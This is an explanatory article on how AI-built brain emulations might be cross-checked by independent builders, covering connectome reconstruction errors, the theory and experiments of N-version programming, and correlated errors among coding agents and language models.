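# Independent reconstruction and cross-checking of AI-built brain emulations

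## How a brain emulation is built and why it is hard to check

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce the behaviour of one particular brain by running the same internal dynamics as that brain, at a chosen level of detail. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a technical roadmap for brain emulation. To build an emulation, a laboratory preserves a brain, images it finely enough to see the connections between its cells, turns the images into a wiring map (a connectome), and runs the map as a program. Nobody has done this for a human brain. Researchers' knowledge of the method comes from worms, flies, young fish and small pieces of mouse and human cortex.

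Image-recognition programs already do most of the tracing, and people correct the results. AI systems may eventually do the correcting and the modelling too, in steps that no person can follow. People would then need another way to check that the finished model matches the brain. One proposal, based on a long-standing practice in safety engineering, is to have several builders, each an AI system or a team, work separately from the same scan, and then to compare their results. How much their agreement would prove depends on where errors enter the work and which of those errors the builders would share.

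### From tissue to running model

The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The first step in reconstructing such a sample is to preserve it. Chemical fixatives lock the cells in place, and heavy metals stain the membranes so that they stand out under an electron microscope. If the fixative arrives late or unevenly, cells swell and the gaps between them close. Where the stain fails to take, the membrane is missing from the image, and no later step can restore it.

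Next, researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle cut the mouse tissue into roughly 28,000 slices and imaged each one (Princeton University, 2025). Slices fold, crack and sometimes go missing. The finest nerve fibres are so thin that one running parallel to the cut may lie within only two or three slices, so a small gap can remove a stretch of it. Software then aligns the images in a stack, where each cell's outline should sit over its outline in the slice below. A slight misalignment can put a thin fibre over its neighbour instead.

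Segmentation assigns each point of the image to a particular cell. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes one of the main tools, the flood-filling network, which is a neural network that starts from a single pixel and adds the other pixels that belong to the same object. It can stop too early where the fibre narrows or the image blurs, cutting one neuron into pieces (a split error). It can also leak through a faint membrane into the next cell, joining pieces of different neurons (a merge error).

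In a simple example, neuron A responds to light and sends signals to C and D, while neuron B responds to sound and sends signals to E and F. If the program cuts A's fibre just before it reaches D, the map loses the connection from A to D and gains a fragment that belongs to no neuron. If the program fuses A with B, the map has one neuron that responds to both light and sound and sends signals to all four targets. This adds four false connections (A to E, A to F, B to C and B to D), so in the running emulation a flash of light would activate E and F, which should respond to sound. The two errors can also combine in a way that leaves every total correct. If the program cuts off A's branch to D and attaches it to B, the map still has the right numbers of neurons, synapses and connections, but D receives signals from the wrong neuron.

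A synapse detector then searches the images for the points where one cell passes signals to another, and records which cell sends and which receives. It can miss a synapse, invent one, or attach a real one to the wrong partner. In the mouse cubic millimetre, such programs found 523 million synapses among about 120,000 neurons. Looking at each synapse for one second would take a person more than sixteen years of continuous work.

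Proofreading, the finding and correcting of errors in an automatic reconstruction, is where the human labour goes. According to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped*, the first automatic segmentation of a female fly brain held millions of errors, and professional and amateur proofreaders spent an estimated 33 years of effort on them. Proofreaders overlook things, and they have to stop somewhere. The mouse tissue shows how hard it can be even to say how far they have got. Princeton University announced in April 2025 that people had proofread a major portion of the diagram; a survey published that September described the proofreading of a small fraction of its neurons as still going on. (Both may be true, since a few large, well-connected cells can account for a good deal of a diagram.)

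The result is a table of numbers, which Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, writes as a matrix. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, with a minus sign if neuron $j$ inhibits its targets. A simulation also needs the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell, which the matrix lacks. Electron microscopy reveals little about the molecules that determine these properties, such as the receptors at a synapse or the ion channels in a membrane. So the next step, assigning cell properties, is partly measurement and partly guesswork.

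A well-known fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 shows how much guesswork is involved. Each neuron in it is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, with a single voltage that rises or falls with incoming signals, leaks back toward a resting level, and produces a spike when it crosses a threshold. As Mineault explains, every neuron received the same resting voltage, threshold, time constant and delay. The strength of a connection was $w_{ij} = g A_{ij}$, with one global constant $g$ that the modellers tuned by trial and error. Remarkably, this works for some circuits. But real neurons differ from one another, and a wrong sign in the matrix $A$ turns a cell that excites its neighbours into one that inhibits them. Recordings of the living brain are of limited help, because very different parameter settings can fit the same recorded activity.

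### Simulation, emulation and what exists in late 2026

Matching recorded behaviour is a weaker achievement than emulating a brain, and the standard definitions separate the two. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Sandberg and Bostrom in reserving "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing those causes at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer very well, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain of the person who wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make something up, whereas an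 emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

In a web summary of their work, Zanichelli and colleagues list what a "minimal brain emulation" needs: nearly all the neurons, an accurate synapse-level connectome, diverse cell types, neuron models at least as detailed as the single-voltage units above, and a time resolution fine enough to capture individual spikes. They add that a model can meet these requirements and still be a poor copy. Faithfulness is a separate measure of how closely the model's predictions match a biological reference. The full text counts a model as whole-brain if it includes 90 percent of the neurons, while the web summary requires 95 percent. For a human brain, the 90 percent threshold would allow a model to omit more than eight billion neurons.

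Mapping has moved quickly. In September 2026 a consortium published the complete central nervous system of a male fruit fly, with about 125 million synaptic connections. It is the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and labour equivalent to 44 years. An earlier map covers a female fly's brain, and *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) describes a map of a female's brain and nerve cord together. Janelia Research Campus' *Fish Fire&Wire* covers the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, about 140,000 neurons, and includes recordings of activity from the same animal. Annotation, a job of about 35 proofreader-years, is still under way, and the project releases numbered snapshots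 as it proceeds. Only fragments of mouse and human brains have been mapped.

Brain modeling has progressed less than brain mapping. The 2024 fly model contains the whole wiring diagram of the female brain and reproduces aspects of feeding and grooming. But Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and that the model does not fly, learn or court. A model's size alone is little evidence that it is an emulation. In the same year, a group at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons, the same number as a human brain, at 1/120 of real speed. The group had extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell, so by the definitions above it was a simulation rather than an emulation. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of a fly and a larval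 zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades.

### Why no small program can check the result

Mathematics has a good way to check work that no person can follow. The author writes a proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Because people can read and test the kernel, it hardly matters whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, how long it is, or whether anyone understands its strategy. A proof can be easy to check this way even if it was very hard to find. Someone must still make sure that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind.

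A reconstruction is harder to check than a proof because no fixed rule determines whether a grey smear is a membrane, and deciding can take the same skill with images as the tracing did. A proof also contains everything needed to judge it, whereas a connectome has to be judged against the tissue it describes, which the method has cut into thin slices. Some errors can be caught mechanically. For instance, a neuron should have one cell body, so an object with two is almost certainly a merge error. Such tests are worth running, but the branch moved from A to B in the toy example would pass this one and could pass many others.

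People can inspect only a small part of a human brain map. In the largest human sample, a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, proofreaders had fully corrected only 104 of about 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Suppose an auditor drew 104 neurons at random from a finished map of that tissue and found every one correct. At 95 percent confidence, nearly 3 percent of the cells, about 450, could still contain errors. A larger sample tightens this bound only slowly, and it doesn't identify which cells are wrong. At the rate of the male fly project, checking all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take people more than 22 million working years, and human neurons are larger and more tangled than a fly's.

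Judging a brain model by its behavior without checking its wiring is risky, as a virtual fly shows. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems described a connectome-based model of a fly's brain joined to a simulated body. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) presents the fly as a work in progress. The company had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to get the brain model and body to walk together. In The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga objects that any random network joined to that body in the same way might walk. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, largely concedes that the result is not a full copy of a fly. The amateur demonstrations that followed the release of the male fly map, with fly brains apparently playing video games, have the same weakness. Mineault examined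 those with public code and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement through the connectome. In some, a flexible trained controller added on top of the wiring produced the behavior. Agreed standards of evaluation would help, but the field does not have them yet.

### Several builders, one scan

Since there is no kernel to check an emulation, redundancy is a natural thing to try. Two or more builders receive the same scan and work independently, each turning the images into a map and the map into a running model. The maps are easy to compare because they share a scan. A cell may be number 17 in one map and number 4,002 in another, but it occupies the same coordinates in the images, so a program can check whether each builder put any two points in the same neuron. The program can then compare the tables of synapses, the properties assigned to each cell, and the running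 models' responses to identical input. Software engineers have done something like this since the 1970s, calling it N-version programming.

Redundancy can be used to detect an error, outvote it, or estimate how many errors remain. People often confuse these uses, which have different requirements.

Two builders are enough to detect errors by comparison. If one map joins two fragments and the other keeps them apart, at least one map is wrong, and someone can check the images at that spot. The comparison does not show which builder made the mistake, and it misses any mistake that both made.

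Outvoting needs at least three builders, and a majority of them must be right at each disputed point. Voting on wiring point by point can also produce a brain that no builder proposed and that could not exist, a problem that a vote on a single number does not have. For example, three builders might disagree about which of the fragments X, Y and Z belong to the same neuron. The first joins all three, the second joins only X and Y, and the third joins only Y and Z. The builders then decide, by two votes to one each time, that X belongs with Y, that Y belongs with Z, and that X does not belong with Z. These three verdicts cannot all be true.

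The overlap between separate searches can be used to estimate how many errors remain, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose two proofreading systems check the same rough segmentation. The first finds 40 real errors and the second finds 50, with 20 on both lists. The first system therefore caught 20 of the second's 50, or 40 percent. If it catches 40 percent of all errors, its 40 finds imply a total of about 100. The two lists together contain 70, so about 30 remain. This estimate assumes that the systems miss errors independently. If there are another 100 errors in places where the images are too poor for either system to notice anything, the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 200. Probability theory and experiments are needed to determine how much such shared failures weaken the case for redundancy.

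Agreement between different builders' emulations is distinct from fidelity to the original brain, and either can occur without the other. Two emulations might come to fire differently from moment to moment because of some trivial difference, even if both are excellent copies. A greater worry is that emulations could agree without being faithful. If the scan doesn't show how quickly a given synapse acts, for example, several builders might all take the same figure from the same textbook. Their models would then agree on that figure even though none of the builders had measured it.

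## What agreement between builders proves in theory

Turning a scan into a map takes a huge number of small decisions, many about whether two fragments belong to the same neuron. Suppose two builders each get 1 percent of these decisions wrong, and their errors are independent. Both will then be wrong on 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent, of the decisions. In a million decisions, each builder makes about 10,000 mistakes, but they share only about 100, so comparing their maps exposes 99 percent of each builder's errors.

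This multiplication often works for hardware, where parts mostly fail by wearing out independently. Errors of judgement are different, because two builders that never communicate can still both go wrong at the same torn slice if it is hard to reconstruct.

### When some places are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out how much this matters in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They treat each program as a random draw from the population of programs that programmers might have written to the same specification. The difficulty of an input $x$, written $\theta(x)$, is the proportion of that population that fails on $x$. For a brain map, $x$ is a decision at some place in the scan, and the population is every builder that a given method of making builders might have produced.

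Now draw two builders separately. At any one place their failures are independent, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. For a place picked at random, the chance of joint failure is the average of $\theta(x)^2$ over all places:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Here $(E[\theta])^2$ is the ideal figure from simple multiplication, and the variance, $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$, measures how much difficulty differs from place to place. The variance is never negative and is zero only if every place is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Separately made versions should therefore fail together more often than chance predicts, even if their makers have had no contact.

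Their illustration uses two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on one makes the 0.6 condition more likely, and therefore a tail on the other more likely too.

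Difficulty in a brain scan probably varies far more than this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2 percent of places are hard, with a failure chance of 0.4, and that the rest are easy, with a failure chance of 0.002. Then

$$E[\theta] = 0.02 \times 0.4 + 0.98 \times 0.002 \approx 0.01$$

$$E[\theta^2] = 0.02 \times 0.4^2 + 0.98 \times 0.002^2 \approx 0.0032$$

Each builder still errs on 1 percent of decisions, but they err together on 0.32 percent, or about 3,200 in a million instead of the ideal 100. When the first builder errs, the chance that the place is a hard one rises from 2 percent to 80 percent, and the second builder has a 32 percent chance of erring there too.

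Making builders more accurate does not necessarily make their errors more independent. If an improvement removed every error at the easy places and none at the hard ones, each builder's error rate would fall to 0.8 percent. The joint rate would stay at 0.32 percent, which is now 50 times what multiplying the two builders' rates predicts. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy program with five possible inputs for which the joint rate is about 110 times the predicted one.

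At the extreme, someone runs the same deterministic builder twice. Every $\theta(x)$ is then either 0 or 1, so $E[\theta^2]$ equals $E[\theta]$ and the second run adds no information. Two builders based on one AI model, with some randomness in how each turns out, fall somewhere between that case and true independence. (For programs written by a single language model, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting delivered less than 30 percent of the gain that independence would allow.)

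*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same algebra to proofreading, with $\theta$ as the chance that a checking method misses a particular fault. The faults that survive one pass tend to be the hard ones to find, so a second pass by the same method finds fewer than it would if the passes were independent. For the same reason, the capture-recapture estimate of remaining errors, which uses the method for counting fish, tends to be too low.

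### Builders that differ by design

If two builders use different methods, they may find different places hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model by giving each method its own difficulty function:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if places that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B. It is negative if those places tend to be easy for B, and then the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The probability of joint failure is zero only if, at every place, at least one of the methods never fails.

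The worked example shows how much difference this requires when each builder keeps its 2 percent of hard places and its overall error rate of 1 percent, and only the overlap between the two sets of hard places varies.

| Share of A's hard places that are also hard for B | Joint failure | Compared with the ideal figure |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.32% | 32 times |
| Half | 0.16% | 16 times |
| One in ten | 0.035% | 3.6 times |
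| One in fifty | 0.01% | equal |
| None | 0.004% | about a third |

Even two builders that share half their hard places would do much better than two of the same kind. But the covariance turns negative only when the overlap drops below one in fifty, the overlap expected by chance. Two programs that read the same images will probably overlap more than that, because a membrane that the stain missed is invisible to both.

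Negative covariance is still possible, and *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes how it can arise. In a pair of programs written for a nuclear reactor protection experiment, certain faults had opposite biases. One program always output a 1 when it was wrong and the other always output a 0, so these faults could never make both wrong at once. Segmentation could be set up similarly, with one builder so cautious that it makes only split errors and another so bold that it makes only merge errors. When both judge whether two fragments belong together, the cautious builder errs only if the fragments do belong together and the bold one only if they don't, so every error shows up as a disagreement. However, this would leave a great many disagreements to settle, and both maps would be worse than one made by a balanced builder.

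Even without negative covariance, one A-builder and one B-builder are at least as reliable as two of either, provided the two same-method pairs would be equally reliable. This is because $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ is never negative, so $E[\theta_A\theta_B]$ can't exceed the average of $E[\theta_A^2]$ and $E[\theta_B^2]$. If B is much weaker, two A-builders may still be the better choice. The guarantee also applies only to joint failure. Littlewood and colleagues note that, for two-out-of-three voting, cases can be constructed in which three different methods do worse than one method used three times.

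### How far agreement should raise confidence

A user of the map who sees two builders agree wants to know the chance that their shared answer is wrong, rather than the chance of joint failure. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a shared answer is wrong equals the chance that the builders agree on a wrong answer divided by the chance that they agree at all.

On yes-or-no questions, two builders that are both wrong must give the same answer. If each builder has an independent error rate of 1 percent, an answer they agree on is wrong about once in 9,800 cases. With the hard and easy places of the worked example, it is wrong about once in 310. A single builder is wrong about once in 100, so agreement in the worked example cuts the risk by a factor of about three, compared with nearly 100 if the errors were independent.

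The value of agreement varies widely around that average. At an easy place, agreement lowers the chance of error from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 250,000. At a hard place, both builders are right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16, so an agreed answer is wrong 31 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 40 percent for one builder alone. Anyone who can tell from the images which places are hard should give agreement there very little weight.

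How much agreement proves also depends on the base rate, and most pairs of fragments in a scan do not belong to the same neuron. Suppose that only one candidate pair in 1,000 does, and that each builder answers wrongly 1 percent of the time whichever answer is true. If one builder proposes a join, the join is real only 9 percent of the time. If two independent builders propose it, the figure rises to 91 percent. About one agreed join in eleven is therefore still false, even under assumptions as favourable as the theory allows.

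Agreement means more when there are many ways to be wrong. Kim, Vouk and McAllister, in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, study a voting rule for questions with $r$ possible answers, of which one is correct. A version is right with probability $p$, and its errors fall evenly on the other $r - 1$ answers. For two independent builders with the same $p$, this gives

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{(1-p)^2/(r-1)}{p^2 + (1-p)^2/(r-1)}$$

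When a fibre breaks off at a hard place, the builders might have to choose which of 101 nearby fragments continues it. Two builders that both choose wrongly will rarely choose the same fragment, so with $p = 0.6$, an agreed choice is wrong only 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the yes-or-no question.

But real errors probably aren't spread evenly among the wrong choices. A broken fibre may have one tempting wrong continuation, such as a fragment of about the right thickness that lines up with the gap. If two mistaken builders pick the same wrong fragment half the time, an agreed choice is wrong 18 percent of the time. If they always pick the same one, the figure returns to 31 percent, however many alternatives there were. Agreement over a whole neuron doesn't solve the problem either. Two builders that trace the same thousand branches are clearly not guessing, but both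 may have made the same bad join at one of them.

### Why adding builders stops helping

If two builders share too many errors, adding more builders of the same kind reduces joint failures, but by much less than if the builders failed independently. The probability that all $n$ builders fail together is $E[\theta^n]$. In the worked example, each new builder multiplies this probability by about 0.4, so a third builder lowers it from 0.32 to 0.13 percent. With independent failures, each new builder would multiply it by 0.01.

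Majority voting helps less. At a hard place, at least two of three builders err with probability 0.35, only slightly below the 0.4 for one builder. Overall, a three-way vote gets 0.7 percent of decisions wrong, compared with 1 percent for a single builder and the 0.03 percent expected if their errors were independent. Eckhardt and Lee calculated a case in which each program failed on average twice in 10,000 runs and the target was fewer than one failure in a billion. Five programs would meet that target if failures were independent, but seventeen were needed with an uneven spread of difficulty that they considered reasonable.

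In some cases no number is enough. Suppose that at 0.1 percent of places the stain has failed so that two fibres look like one, and every builder joins them. This is a common cause, and it makes $\theta$ equal to 1 at those places. Call their share $c$, and let builders err independently elsewhere at a rate $q$ of 1 percent. Then

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ fail}) = c + (1-c)\,q^n$$

The joint failure rate is 0.11 percent with two builders and 0.1001 percent with three, and it never falls below 0.1 percent. However many builders agree, their agreement alone cannot justify more than 99.9 percent confidence in a yes-or-no answer. (In this model, unanimity among a hundred builders is actually weaker evidence than unanimity among three. Of a hundred builders that each slip 1 percent of the time, at least one usually does, so complete agreement starts to look like a sign of a common cause.)

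Voting can make matters worse. When more than half of the possible builders would get a question wrong, a larger panel is more likely to return the wrong answer, and a very large one is almost certain to. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which seven versions do better than fewer or more. Political theorists have found the same limit. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large enough group of independent, better-than-chance voters is almost sure to be right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes rival theorems in which even extremely large groups remain fallible.

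Builders can also make the same errors because a chance event affected both of their developments. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, add a further covariance term for such events. For example, two builders might train on one dataset that has an even chance of mislabelling a rare type of synapse. With correct labels neither builder errs on that type, and with wrong labels each independently errs 20 percent of the time. Averaged over both cases, each builder's chance of error is 10 percent, and multiplying the two gives a joint chance of 1 percent. The true joint chance is half of 20 percent squared, or 2 percent.

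If each builder instead had its own dataset, prepared separately but with the same odds of bad labels, the chance of joint failure would drop back to 1 percent. Salako and Strigini prove more generally that, for two otherwise identical development processes, replacing a shared influence with two independent draws from the same distribution never raises the expected rate of joint failure. Removing the shared influence does not by itself guarantee this. Two builders that gave up a good common dataset for poor private ones might fail together more often, because each would fail more often.

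### The number that theory leaves out

All of this depends on the covariance, and the theory does not supply its value. To estimate $\theta(x)$ at even one place, a laboratory would need many separately developed builders to try there, and a project that can afford only two or three cannot do this. If the covariance is unknown, two builders that each err on 1 percent of decisions could both err on anywhere from zero to 1 percent of them. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. They also stress that the models describe averages over all the versions that might have been made, and that a particular pair can be much better or much worse.

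Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way round the problem for one kind of system. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which can shut down its reactor through a complex software system or a much simpler hard-wired one. They ask how likely the simple system is to contain any design fault, rather than how often it fails. Multiplying the chance that the complex system fails on a given demand by the chance that the simple one has a design fault gives an upper limit on the chance that both fail, provided both probabilities are known. This works only if the second system is simple enough that it could credibly have no design faults. A rule that only flags neurons with two cell bodies might be simple enough, but a builder that has to interpret grey smears throughout a brain would not be.

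The remaining option is to measure how often agreed answers are wrong in places where someone knows the correct answer. By the standard calculation that Littlewood and colleagues give, 99 percent confidence in an error rate below 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 randomly chosen cases without an error, and a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000. A laboratory would therefore have to verify some 46,000 agreed decisions, and find every one correct, before it had evidence for an error rate close to the roughly 1 in 9,800 of the ideal case at the start of this section. The result would hold only for those builders, on tissue and images like the ones it had checked.

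## Experiments on independently written software

Only measurement can show how often separately made versions fail together. This is easiest to measure in software, because many programmers can work from one specification and a trusted program can check every output.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program takes simulated radar echoes as points on a plane, checks fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project but could use any textbook. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Every student got a different set because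 a common set might have filtered out faults that several programs shared.

The experimenters ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input they compared a program's 241 outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, about 127 such inputs would have been expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a particular Irvine program failed on the same input each time. By chance, the two would have been expected to fail together less than once.

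Some of the shared faults were gaps in reasoning. The program has to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and one way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, because the surrounding algorithms differed. Whenever the second program failed, the first did too. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. That mistake made programs fail together on only eight inputs, so a shared misunderstanding does not always cause many shared failures.

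*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found that apparently unrelated errors can make programs fail on the same inputs. This happens because some special cases are difficult for several parts of the solution at once. Similarly, a crease in a brain slice could cause one builder to lose a branch and another to misplace a synapse.

### The dispute over the result

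Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a founder of N-version programming, and several of his former students thought Knight and Leveson's experiment had tested casual classroom programming and not their method. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics complained that the problem was small, the testing was light and no discipline was imposed, and they conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own experiment, six teams had each written a flight-control program in a different language. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

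Knight and Leveson answered that their students' programs failed on an average of 7 in 10,000 inputs, much less often than the UCLA programs with published failure rates. They also objected that counting identical faults does not measure coincident failures, since programs with unrelated faults had failed together. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. A NASA-led team tested 20 programs from four universities for independence and again rejected it.

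The critics also argued that the UCLA task was larger and left more room for variety, because its specification ran to 64 pages, against six for the missile problem. Knight and Leveson pointed out that much of the extra length was instructions on which algorithms to use and which intermediate results to produce for comparison, so the programs ended up with nearly the same design. Laboratories comparing brain maps would face a similar trade-off. If they compare builders' work after alignment, after segmentation and after synapse detection, they can trace a disagreement to the step that caused it. But every builder then has to divide the work into those steps, which rules out builders that would combine two of them and have different weaknesses.

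Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a vote goes wrong only when programs make similar errors at the same time, whereas the experiment counted every case in which a majority of programs failed, even if their errors differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has still failed to do its job. That is right for an aircraft, which needs an answer at once. Joseph's objection has more force for brains than it had for missiles, because a brain map isn't needed immediately and, when two builders make different errors, their disagreement at least shows someone where to look.

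Knight and Leveson concluded that the versions did not fail independently on this problem, and that nobody should promise extreme reliability by assuming that they would. They did not claim that N-version programming was useless. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that multiple versions can be well worth having even if their failures are correlated. He judged several channels in parallel significantly better than one state-of-the-art version, and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

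The 1986 programs give him some support. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a single program failed on average 698 times in a million, while a majority vote of three failed 37 times, about 95 percent less often. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed only about once in a million, so assuming independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

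Hatton also expected voting to help more as the versions improved, but the evidence conflicts. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst of the 1986 programs one by one, the benefit of voting first fell from 19-fold to 7-fold, then climbed unevenly to 92-fold. With the NASA programs, voting mostly helped less where single programs were more reliable. It only about halved failures in the test conditions where they were most reliable, but cut failures 64-fold in a condition where they failed on 0.6 percent of inputs. So even if voting works well among mediocre builders, it may not help much among excellent ones.

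### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*) gave the original specification of the missile problem to AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs on their own. They combined five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200-case screen. They then tested those 48 on a million inputs, the same number used for the students' programs.

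| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected from independent failures | about 127 | about 115 |
| Mean failures per million, one program | 698 | 387 |
| Mean failures per million, vote of three | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' when used individually but more often when used in groups of three, mainly because of a mistake about circles.

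Two of the fifteen conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test is to find the smallest circle that encloses them. Many of the agents instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same for a triangle whose angles are all 90 degrees or less, but not for a flatter one. Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1). A circle of radius 5 centred midway between the first two encloses all three, yet the circle passing through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, and a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly concludes that they do not. Ron and colleagues found this error in programs by agents from different vendors and in all three languages. (Of the five agent systems, only OpenAI's Codex produced no admitted program that failed.)

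The mistake also explains why voting cut the mean number of failures much more than the 95th percentile, the level that only the worst 5 percent exceed. The mean fell from 387 for single programs to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three, but the 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419. The published counts fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and one other pair fails together on ten more. On each of those 419 inputs, a random program has a 37.5 percent chance of being wrong, and a random group of three has a 31 percent chance. Voting does little for hard inputs like these, which Eckhardt and Lee's model describes. Much of the fall in the mean came from a single bad program that accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half the total, and that almost any two partners could outvote.

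One problem could be a fluke, but a much broader study points the same way. Nogueira and colleagues used twelve language models, 224 programming-contest problems and five programming languages. They scored each vote by the fraction it achieved of the gain that independent failures would have given:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\text{reliability of the vote} - \text{average reliability of its members}}{\text{reliability if independent} - \text{average reliability of its members}}$$

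Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five, which corresponds to an effectiveness of 0.43 and 0.44. When a single model wrote all the versions, the case mentioned earlier, effectiveness was only 0.27 with three versions and 0.24 with five. The choice of models mattered most, while varying the programming language helped a little and varying the prompt hardly at all. The best pairing, OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.69 with five versions. However, no combination beat the best single model.

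Some of the apparent variety was also superficial. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs and found that 34 programs for one problem failed in 16 different patterns. Most of the 34 made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. The researchers consider contest problems a best case for independence, since each has a precise statement and one correct behaviour. But they left out the largest frontier models, and today's frontier models might do better or worse.

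### Shared errors across language models

Models from different companies appear to make the same mistakes outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer shared more errors, as did models of similar size. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

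Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A value of zero means the two models agree no more often than independent models would. The value rose with capability, even though each comparison paired models from different developers.

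This seems to conflict with Nogueira and colleagues, whose stronger models had failures less like those of other models. The two kinds of study measure different things, since a multiple-choice question offers every model the same tempting wrong answers, while a program can go wrong in many more ways. Faulty answer keys may also contribute. If the official answer to a question is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Reconstructions scored against expert annotation could have the same problem if good builders agree with one another and the expert is wrong.

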